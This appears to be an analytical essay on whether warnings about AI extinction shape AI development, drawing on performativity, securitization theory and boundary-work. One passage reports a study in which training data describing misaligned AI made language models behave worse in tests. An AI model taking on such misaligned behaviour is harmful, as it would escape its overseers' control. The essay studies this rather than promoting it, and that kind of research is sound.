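The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the term "performative" for utterances that perform an action rather than describe one. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet. Such utterances work only in the right circumstances. In one of Austin's examples, someone without the authority to name a ship calls it the *Mr Stalin*, and the naming fails.

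Austin at first contrasted performatives with statements of fact. He gave up the contrast because, as Ortmann explains in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, he realised that stating a fact is also an act. Someone who says "The door is open" may be informing or reminding a listener. Austin therefore separated what people do *in* saying something, such as placing a bet, from what they bring about *by* saying it, such as offending the person they bet against. The first depends on conventions, and the second on how listeners react. Securitization theorists apply the first concept to declarations of a threat.

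In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described a case of the second kind, the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is in trouble, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts. If a forecast of heavy traffic persuades enough drivers to stay at home, the roads will be clear.

AI warnings resemble the bank rumour more than the bet. Nobody can make AI dangerous just by declaring that it is, but people's reactions might make it more or less dangerous. This is possible because people are still building AI. By contrast, Ortmann points out that astronomers can reclassify Pluto without affecting it.

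### Option pricing and MacKenzie's four grades

In 1998 the sociologist Michel Callon argued that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". Donald MacKenzie tested the idea on financial options in a study that appears in *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007).

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a set price, on or before a set date. For example, someone might pay $3 for the right to buy a share for $50 at any time in the next three months. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, published a way to calculate what an option should cost. They showed that a trader could, in theory, combine an option with a constantly adjusted holding of shares and cash so that gains and losses cancelled out. This riskless combination should earn the same as a risk-free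 loan, because otherwise traders could profit without risk, and the option's price follows from that. The only input traders cannot look up is volatility, or how much the share price will fluctuate.

MacKenzie distinguishes four grades of performativity. The third is named after Barry Barnes, the co-founder of the Strong Programme. The last column applies the grades to a hypothetical AI warning.

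| Grade | Definition | Option pricing | An AI warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the theory in practice | Traders consulted sheets of prices from the model | An adviser cites the warning in a briefing |
| Effective | Using it makes a difference | Firms used the model to coordinate traders in different cities | A government funds tests it would not otherwise have funded |
| Barnesian | Using it makes the world more like the theory's description | Prices moved towards the model's prices | Companies race, and extinction becomes more likely |
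| Counterperformative | Using it makes the world less like the description | A use of the theory may have worsened a crash that the model treated as almost impossible | Companies take precautions, and extinction becomes less likely |

People who warn of extinction generally hope their warnings will be counterperformative, meaning that the warnings will help prevent the extinction they predict. In a pricing model, the same effect is a failure, because using the model makes it less accurate.

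The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein's securities firm had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices. Gladstein recalled that on the first day, options to buy shares were selling for perhaps 30–40% more than the model's prices. He rang Scholes in a panic and called the model a joke. Scholes consulted Merton and told Gladstein that the model was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to trade with.

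Other traders soon joined in. Black sold monthly sheets of the model's option prices, at $300 for 100 stocks, which traders rolled up and carried around the trading floor. They sold options priced above the sheets and bought those priced below, which would tend to push market prices towards the model's. Even sellers who thought the model's prices were too low had to match them or lose business.

The economist Mark Rubinstein found that prices of options traded between August 1976 and August 1978 typically deviated from the model by about 2%. For stock index options in the 1980s, the deviation was about 1%. The close fit disappeared after the US stock market crashed on 19 October 1987, and it had not returned when MacKenzie wrote about it almost twenty years later.

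The fall from 30–40% to 2% probably exaggerates the improvement. Gladstein compared market prices with prices based on an estimate of future volatility. Rubinstein's test was easier to pass because he calculated the volatility that best fitted the market prices, then checked whether options on the same share were consistent with one another.

MacKenzie calls the evidence that the model changed prices circumstantial. Trading costs also fell in this period, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model, which made its assumptions more realistic. MacKenzie rejects the view that the model was simply right and traders gradually found this out. He argues that if it described the only stable way for a mature market to price options, its pattern would not have vanished in 1987. This is a good argument against the claim that the fit was inevitable, but it does not show how much of the fit was due to people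 using the model.

The crash may also be a case of counterperformativity. Some investors had protected themselves with "portfolio insurance", a strategy based on option theory that required them to sell as prices fell. Their selling may have deepened the crash, although nobody has proved this or ruled it out.

MacKenzie rejects the idea that any formula could have become true if enough important people had backed it. Other traders would have profited from a bad formula's mistakes until people abandoned it. AI warnings are limited in a similar way, because they cannot bring about extinction through AI unless it is possible to build an AI system that could cause it.

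### When "performative" means too little

Healy (2006), a sociologist, worries that it is too easy to call an economic theory performative. Markets consist of what people do, so in a trivial sense people "perform" every market. The same is true of the AI industry, so a critic who calls a warning performative says very little unless they name an effect the warning has.

The word "performativity" has also spread widely. In *The modes of performativity* (2025), Unal, Polillo and colleagues, who include MacKenzie, counted 6,741 works that used it and found that its success had led to fragmentation. They argue that a description changes the world only under certain conditions, such as credible speakers and a receptive audience. An analyst of AI warnings would therefore need to find out who listened and what they did differently as a result, which much of the research on AI risk texts does not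 do.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries in three manifestos

The STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff defines sociotechnical imaginaries as shared visions of desirable futures that are "institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed". A national plan to prosper through AI could be an example. A prediction of extinction fits this definition awkwardly because almost nobody wants extinction, but the safe future that the warning is meant to protect fits better.

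In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev used the concept to compare three groups. They chose one text for each:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by Marc Andreessen, for those who want to accelerate AI
- the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, for critics who focus on present harms

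They asked the same questions of each text: what future it describes, whose values it promotes, what role it gives science, and how much power to change course it attributes to people. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for superintelligence research. Andreessen wants free markets and little regulation. DAIR wants affected communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse it.

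Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its solution. They argue that such stories narrow the choices governments consider. But saying that something will happen unless we act is a claim about what action can achieve, much like a doctor's warning about an untreated infection. The texts do all tend to present one solution as the only one.

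Three texts also can't represent everyone in three large and varied groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in several governments' policies, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how the ideas got there. Officials might have taken them from lobbyists or the press, or reached them independently.

### The review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues covered far more texts. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates and read the abstracts of the rest. They then assessed 110 articles and dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria, leaving 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

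They found that many of the papers compared AI loosely with humans, and that a considerable share linked loss of control to machine consciousness or similar inner states. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on.

Their point about estimates is the most relevant to performativity. A number seems objective, so it gives authority to the person who produces it. If a paper concludes that some measure would reduce the risk by a certain percentage, readers may feel they ought to adopt the measure. This is plausible, but the researchers studied the papers, not their readers.

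The databases also leave out most of the blogs, books and preprints where people argue about extinction, and the researchers suspect that many critics publish elsewhere too. The researchers conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritise. The review is decent evidence that many of the papers are poorly argued, but much weaker evidence that the extinction claim is false, because there may be better arguments outside them.

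### How a warning could raise the danger

People who fear that AI will be dangerous may decide to race to build it first. This seems to be part of how OpenAI began. Sam Altman co-founded the company ten months after he blogged about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence. Windows Central reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the founders did not trust Demis Hassabis of DeepMind with so much power. Emails disclosed in a lawsuit support this and show a fear that Hassabis could become a "dictator". That fear is partly about who would control AI, which is different from a fear that nobody would control it.

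Altman still reasons similarly. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), he said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and the people most mindful of AI's effects on society might lose their influence over the technology.

A race could increase the danger by leaving less time for safety work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company might cut its safety testing to release a product sooner, and its rivals might do the same to keep up. They would all end up in the same relative positions, with less testing than any of them wanted. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, wrote about the search for a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping AI working towards human goals: "The faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

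There is less evidence that warnings keep the race going. Since ChatGPT's success, companies have had ordinary commercial reasons to compete, and they might move just as fast if nobody mentioned extinction.

Grba (2025) asserts in *Insidious Imaginaries* that speculation about AI drives what the industry does, but does not measure the effect. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and rapid progress then made people more worried.

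Their explanation fits the boom well, but fear of AI had helped to create OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. However, the introduction was not itself a warning, and Yudkowsky had once wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, as Hagey (2025) recounts in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of his fears from that of his earlier enthusiasm.

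**Secrecy.** In January 2016 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed his colleagues about an article on the dangers of sharing AI research openly. He agreed that openness might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. This is unusually direct evidence that a warning affected a company's thinking. In 2023 OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for not publishing how it had built GPT-4. Secrecy may keep dangerous methods from reckless people, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find a company's mistakes.

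**Training data.** Language models learn from text, including text about AI. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave notably worse in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

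This is the closest known parallel in AI to Barnesian performativity, because the description changes the system itself. But the models were small by current standards, and a bad test score is very far from extinction. The results also suggest that developers can address the problem by changing the mix of text in their training data, without anyone having to stop giving warnings.

### How a warning could lower the danger

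Warnings can also lead to precautions. Britain opened an institute to test advanced AI models in November 2023, six months after the statement on extinction. Now called the AI Security Institute, it studies both catastrophic and more immediate risks. Another example is California's SB 53, which imposes reporting duties on large developers. Swoboda and colleagues argue that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now, because it widens the range of risks that rules might address.

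These examples are better evidence that governments responded to concern about AI than that those responses made anyone safer. A test reduces the danger only if a company acts on the result. Governments can also reverse their policies. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The same warning may have both kinds of effect. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. They then started a company that does a great deal of safety research and is also one of OpenAI's main competitors.

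### Should someone who sees a danger speak?

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to warn the public about AI. All the figures here are invented.

| What happens | Chance of this response | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher says nothing | – | 10% |
| The warning leads to precautions | 50% | 2% |
| The warning leads to a race | 50% | 16% |

If the researcher speaks, the average risk is half of 2% plus half of 16%, or 9%. That is slightly lower than the 10% risk of staying silent, even though there is an even chance that the warning will make things worse. If the chance that people respond with precautions were below about 43%, silence would be safer.

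The result also depends on how dangerous AI is without a warning. Suppose that risk is only 1%. Precautions again remove four-fifths of it, leaving 0.2%, and a race again adds six percentage points, making it 7%. The average of the two is 3.6%, so the warning more than triples the risk.

But perhaps a race multiplies the existing risk instead of adding a fixed amount. In the first example, it made the risk 1.6 times as high. If it does the same here, the race brings the risk to 1.6% and the average is 0.9%. Speaking then lowers the risk, but only by a tenth of a percentage point, which might not outweigh the warning's other drawbacks. To choose between these versions, the researcher needs to know how a race would make AI more dangerous.

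If AI could not cause extinction, every risk in the table would be zero, and neither a race nor precautions would change that. So a critic who objects that warnings make extinction more likely accepts that AI could cause it. A critic who thinks the risk is zero can still object to a race for other reasons, such as wasted money or faulty products.

Interest-based analysis might improve the two 50% figures in this calculation by studying what companies and governments stand to gain from racing or from taking care. The 10%, 2% and 16% are estimates of how dangerous AI would be under different conditions, and improving them requires studying AI.

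## Securitization: how an issue becomes an existential threat in politics

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it, which might include secrecy, mass surveillance or detention without trial. Critics of AI warnings have borrowed the theory to ask what talk of extinction might allow governments to do.

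### The Copenhagen School model

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars at the time wanted to extend security beyond armies to poverty, human rights and the environment. Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) explains that Buzan and Wæver, who worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, thought a broader definition could lead to excessive responses outside the control of law. They kept the word "security" for matters of survival and studied how people get an issue treated as one.

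The model has five parts:

- The securitizing actor declares the threat. This is usually someone with authority, such as a minister.
- The referent object is the thing that the actor says must survive, such as a state, an economy or a species.
- The existential threat is whatever the actor says endangers it.
- The audience is the group whose acceptance the actor needs, such as voters, legislators or generals.
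- The exceptional measures are actions that would break the normal rules of politics.

Suppose a minister tells parliament that a hostile AI system is about to disable the power grid and asks for the right to close any data centre without a court order. The Copenhagen School calls this a securitizing move. The issue becomes securitized only if parliament accepts both the threat and the need for the new power. If the minister instead proposes safety standards and members argue about the cost, AI remains an ordinary political issue.

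### What speakers do and what audiences accept

Securitization scholars disagree about whether to focus on the declaration or on the circumstances around it. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq, who leads the sociological side, treats securitization as a strategic practice whose outcome depends on the setting, the audience's existing feelings and the power of both speaker and listeners. The philosophical side, which is closer to Wæver, relies on Austin's idea that people perform acts in speaking.

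Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, defends the philosophical version, arguing that a declaration of security can change people's rights and duties, for example by authorising a government to do something it could not do before. Deterrence is different, because no convention can make an enemy feel deterred. Researchers can therefore identify the kind of act a speaker performed from the words and the conventions behind them, but they need other evidence to learn whether it frightened or persuaded anyone.

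Vuori also worries that if circumstances produce securitization, nobody in particular is to blame for it. Circumstances are also endless, which makes cases hard to compare.

Balzacq complains that the philosophical version leaves out the audience. Vuori replies by distinguishing audiences that offer moral support from those that can grant powers. In the example above, a crowd might cheer the minister, but only parliament can change the law. This distinction helps in studying AI warnings because critics often point to frightened newspaper readers without identifying anyone who then authorised an exceptional measure.

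Securitization can also succeed to different degrees, and Vuori cites a scale that runs from overwhelming failure, through precarious and conflicted success, to overwhelming success. A failed attempt can still affect later debates, and a successful one can lead to a disastrous policy.

The sociological version is more useful for asking who benefits, because it examines why an audience went along with a speaker. It also takes far more work, since an analyst who has only read the text of a warning can say what the speakers tried to do, but not whether they succeeded.

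### Sears on protecting humanity

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. The political scientist Nathan Sears applied this to all of humanity. In *Existential security* (2020), he proposed a security policy with humankind's survival as its central value and mutual restraint as one of its methods.

Sears then asked why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, finds that the deciding factor is whether the great powers agree or compete. In each of his cases, people who described a danger to humanity and called for restraint were opposed by others who saw a threat to the nation and wanted strength. When the national security view prevailed, efforts to protect humanity tended to fail.

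The control of atomic energy is one of his examples. In 1946 the United States, which already had the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb until the Americans gave up theirs. Each side came to fear falling behind the other more than it feared the weapon itself.

Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023) lists cases in which Sears thought the great powers had agreed to take extraordinary action, including nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter. Sears counted climate change, biodiversity loss and AI among the failures. Belfield, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

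It is also hard to tell from such cases how much the framing mattered. Rivalry between great powers could cause both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing how people talk would achieve little. The problems also differ in difficulty. Sears also counts the protection of the ozone layer as a success, but it required replacing a limited group of chemicals, which is much easier than replacing fossil fuels.

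Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that treating a threat as a matter of national security can sometimes protect everyone. The United States ended its biological weapons programme for national security reasons before states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Similarly, if the US government made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. But a government that thinks it must win a race may take less care, and a rival that expects to lose might attack that government's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells believe the result depends more on what a government thinks the threat is and how it responds than on whom it wants to protect.

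### Futerman on *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the United States had to build it first. The researcher Gideon Futerman replied that Aschenbrenner was promoting the kind of national framing that Sears had found damaging.

Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". Only one of the seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity, while three described an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner worried most about China or another adversary stealing an AI model that could automate AI research.

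Aschenbrenner's essay presented a huge government project to build superintelligence as close to inevitable. Futerman thinks such a project is unlikely unless people first accept that AI is a matter of national survival, which the essay encourages them to do. Officials would then make decisions in secret, and scientists who wanted more caution would lose influence, as some atomic scientists did in the 1940s. Slowing down would be difficult even with a comfortable lead. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed.

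Readers raised several objections, including that Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could solve alignment in months, given enough of a lead. A lead of a year or two might give them that time, but a month or two would not. If so, racing could make the world safer. Securitization theory can't resolve this disagreement about AI, although Futerman's historical examples are a reason to doubt that a government would use its lead to slow down.

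Another reader spotted a circular argument. Sears defines macrosecuritization failure partly as a failure to reduce the danger, so Futerman could not show that a national framing is dangerous just by appealing to the definition. Futerman conceded that the wording was poor. The claim that a national framing *causes* states to fail needs evidence.

A more practical objection was that neither a pause nor a global agreement seemed likely, so people worried about extinction might achieve more by working with national security officials. Futerman answered that a dangerous alternative is still unwise even if cooperation is unlikely, and that governments can adopt technical standards, model testing and legal duties without treating AI as a security emergency.

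Futerman makes a good case that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause with hardly any argument. There is less evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay changed what governments did. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, but crediting Aschenbrenner with that would require evidence that the commissioners relied on his essay. He also founded an AI investment firm, so he might gain from an AI boom, but this doesn't show that he was wrong about China or alignment.

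### Threats and risks in 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 "speech acts" from US government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first reading. They published total counts for nine of the codes: security (1,367), risk (1,135), control (659), militarization (575), regulation (457), protection (388), threat (383), impact (293) and adversary (255).

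They then used the codes and a closer reading to sort the texts into three categories, adapted from research on climate policy:

| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct danger to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can manage |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goals |

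Two government documents show the contrast between threat and risk. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codes and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department speech, fitted normal politics.

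The researchers also counted how often pairs of codes appeared together. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization". At least in these texts, people who wrote about catastrophe and people who wrote about military rivalry seem to have been mostly concerned with different problems.

Most of the scientific and technical texts treated humanity as what needed protecting. The researchers classified the 2023 statement on extinction as threat-based, because its signatories named an existential danger and compared it with nuclear war. They classified statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk-based. The scientists also mentioned existential risks, but proposed research and international rules.

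Whether the 2023 statement counts as securitization is debatable. Its signatories used the word "risk" and asked only that governments and others make the problem a priority. Governments have responded to pandemics and nuclear weapons with emergency powers, but also with vaccine research and treaties, so comparing AI to them does not by itself show that the signatories wanted exceptional measures.

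A study of 25 texts from one country cannot show how common each kind of language is in American politics, let alone elsewhere. Long reports also contribute far more to the totals than one-sentence statements. The differences between documents may partly reflect their authors' jobs, since a national security commission will write about armed forces. The researchers suggest that Trump's first administration talked more of threats and Biden's more of risks, but they say the evidence is inconclusive. They chose CNN and *The New York Times* to represent the press, yet their reference list includes no article from either.

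Nor can the codes show whether any audience accepted what it read. That would require evidence such as votes, budgets or interviews with officials.

Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study and has an obvious interest in governments taking such risks seriously. Even so, they recommend moving AI towards normal politics over time. They thank Futerman for comments, so their study and Futerman's essay are not entirely independent.

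### Andy Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

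Burnham fits the role of securitizing actor well. He wanted to protect human control over AI, and by implication humanity. His audiences included MPs, the public, AI companies and the other governments of the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

Burnham was less definite about the threat. In a transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister reads from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The institute wrote that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more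 powerful systems. Burnham told the MPs that he did not want "to alarm anybody", and stressed what AI could do for health and productivity.

He hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks.
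- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham used the language of security to call for ordinary regulation. He *asked* companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. His most intrusive idea was that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories, but American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. He also set up a Cabinet committee, which governments do routinely. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was arguably closer to an exceptional measure than anything Burnham proposed.

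The firmest legal duties he announced concerned cyberattacks, a more immediate danger. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. The government promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which Parliament would debate like any other bill.

Burnham's intervention was closest to what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call risk-based macrosecuritization. That classification would change if he asked for the power to bypass the courts and Parliament to stop companies from training models.

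The companies may have influenced the warning. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and told the MPs that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried and wanted governments to intervene. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. An analyst looking for self-interest could compare what the companies requested in private with what the compact eventually requires, especially on disclosure.

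Sears's thesis suggests that the compact will depend on the great powers. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham spoke there about common rules. The White House feared losing ground to China. In November Burnham described his principles as "global guardrails" and credited Trump with the word, perhaps to make them easier for Washington to accept.

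### Who would hold the powers?

A warning on behalf of all humanity can justify much wider powers than a nationalist one, even though it may seem safer. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that Sears's proposal was itself a securitizing move. Any claim to protect humanity requires somebody to decide what humanity's interests are and which measures are necessary. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would make these decisions, and that powerful states would present their own interests as everyone's.

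Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as if they were threats. A threat is direct and close, while a risk may be distant and uncertain. If governments apply emergency thinking to every condition that might lead to catastrophe, they could find reasons to control almost anything. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers whether preventing some future technological disasters might require global surveillance.

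The worry applies to some proposals for AI more than others. An international body that could inspect any computer in the world would have enormous power, while inspectors would have much less under a treaty that covered only the few data centres able to train the most capable models, particularly if it had an expiry date and let companies appeal. States have cooperated against a global threat without setting up a world government before, when they protected the ozone layer.

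In a September 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes, Sears himself asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work had glossed over differences between communities. Hobson and Corry's argument is a good reason to look closely at who would run a global AI regime, but leaving AI to companies and rival states also gives a few people a great deal of power.

### Does the threat have to be real?

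The Copenhagen School studies how people construct security issues, without claiming that the threats are imaginary. In Futerman's example, one country builds a coal power station near its border, and the pollution kills ten people a year in the country next door. Almost nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. The deaths are real in both cases, but people treat only the missile as a security issue.

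Wæver sets aside whether a threat is real. He and his co-authors doubted that anyone had an objective measure of security, and wanted to study what happens when people accept that something threatens their survival. They generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, partly because governments can use security as an excuse to expand their power. Someone can share that preference and still believe the danger is real. Some of their critics think climate change is so serious that governments should treat it as an emergency.

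A critic who shows that someone has securitized AI may have found a good reason to oppose a particular law or surveillance programme, but has not shown that the extinction claim is false.

The political theorist Rita Floyd thinks scholars should also be able to say when securitization is morally right. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she develops a just securitization theory, modelled on theories of just war. Before anyone resorts to exceptional measures, she requires that:

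- a real existential threat exists, with a sufficiently high probability of causing the harm
- the thing under threat deserves protection
- the securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect it
- the expected good outweighs the expected harm
- securitization has a better chance of success than the alternatives

Humanity presumably deserves protection, so the dispute about AI would concern the other conditions. The probability requirement is especially difficult because two people might both accept the median estimate of 5% from the 2024 survey of AI researchers but disagree about whether that is high enough to justify emergency powers when everyone's life is at stake.

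A critic could also accept that the threat is real but oppose emergency powers, on the grounds that ordinary regulation would work at least as well. Burnham's proposals are consistent with that view.

Floyd's theory requires the securitizing actor to be sincere, so the question of who benefits is directly relevant. If an executive demanded emergency restrictions on AI mainly to shut out competitors, the demand would fail that requirement, whether or not the threat was real.

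## Boundary-work: how AI safety and AI ethics compete for authority

A government that wants advice on AI has to decide who counts as an expert. Boundary-work is sociologists' term for efforts to gain or defend authority by distinguishing real experts from others. AI safety and AI ethics researchers both do this when they argue that officials and funders should listen to them rather than to the other group.

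The concept of boundary-work comes from Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Gieryn, a sociologist, studied how scientists themselves distinguish science from non-science when money and standing depend on it. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's proposal that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it.

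### Gieryn's three purposes

John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted to expand scientists' authority and win them more public money and teaching posts. Clergy and engineers stood in his way. The Church strongly influenced education, and the government still asked it to call national days of prayer against cholera and cattle plague. Engineers got the credit for steam engines and telegraphs, which many Britons thought owed little to science.

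Tyndall described science as useful and tied to observable facts when he argued against the clergy. He backed a proposal, never carried out, for the nation to pray for the patients of one hospital so that people could compare death rates before and after. He described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading Homer, when he argued against the engineers. He said brewers had learned how to make good beer but not why their methods worked, so they couldn't explain why a batch went sour.

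Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, because science really is both practical and theoretical. Tyndall emphasised whichever feature set science apart from the rival he was facing. Public money for civil science had reached £2 million a year by 1914. Gieryn thinks Tyndall's arguments helped, although the timing alone can't show how much.

One use of boundary-work is to expel rivals. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the theory that bumps on the head reveal a person's character. The city's anatomists said it was not science. William Hamilton, a philosopher on their side, tested Combe's claim that the brain's cerebellum was larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He also invited the public to check phrenology for themselves, while Hamilton insisted that only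 trained people could judge it.

Combe failed to get a chair at Edinburgh University, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. The anatomists had reputations and posts to protect, but they were right that bumps on the head don't reveal character. Showing that someone is doing boundary-work therefore doesn't settle whether they are right. Physiologists later adopted some of the ideas behind phrenology without letting Combe in, so an expelled group can also be right about some things.

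In 1982, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons, and the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at one optics conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel defended universities' autonomy by sharply distinguishing the basic knowledge they produce from military technology. Although both claims can be true, the panel blurred that distinction when it wanted funding, hinting elsewhere in its report that universities needed more money because basic research was essential to technological progress.

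### Coding the charges

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collected the charges that the AI safety and AI ethics communities make against each other, presenting the two sides as stereotypes without endorsing them. The table sorts some of these charges, and some of the claims behind them, by Gieryn's purposes.

| Purpose | From the ethics side | From the safety side |
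|---|---|---|
| Expanding authority | AI's problems are social at root, and safety researchers overlook this | The main problem is technical, and it threatens everyone |
| Expelling rivals | Extinction work is pseudo-religious, or gives probabilities without evidence | Ethics concerns are politically one-sided "pet issues", or arguments about status |
| Protecting autonomy | Safety researchers help recruit for companies that cause harm, and some political advisers have conflicts of interest | Competition and geopolitics partly determine AI's future, whatever developers do |

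The third row involves the most guesswork. The ethics charge could help independent scholars keep their distance from the companies. The safety claim could protect developers from blame, much as the 1982 panel protected universities from blame for Soviet weapons. But people might also make either claim just because they believe it.

The best-known attempt at expulsion uses the acronym TESCREAL, which critics of AI safety coined for seven overlapping movements. They include transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority). Some of these critics say that the safety community's concerns are rooted in eugenics. If officials accepted this, they might treat safety researchers as followers of an ideology instead of experts. Others, including some people outside AI safety,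 reply that the acronym lumps distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who support doing so believe.

Safety researchers have their own ways of excluding rivals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that they call ethics scholars "AI capability deniers" and dismiss the problems those scholars study as "non-technical". Roytburg and Miller describe a milder criticism in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which is that engineers can't easily turn a call for justice into a change to a model.

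Some of these charges are also arguments. If safety researchers do give probabilities without evidence, their work has a real flaw, and classifying the complaint as boundary-work doesn't answer it. The same is true of the complaint that ethics scholars are too vague about what engineers should change. But calling something a "pet issue" gives no reason to think it is unimportant. An analyst should therefore record whether each charge comes with a reason that others can check, as well as what purpose it might serve.

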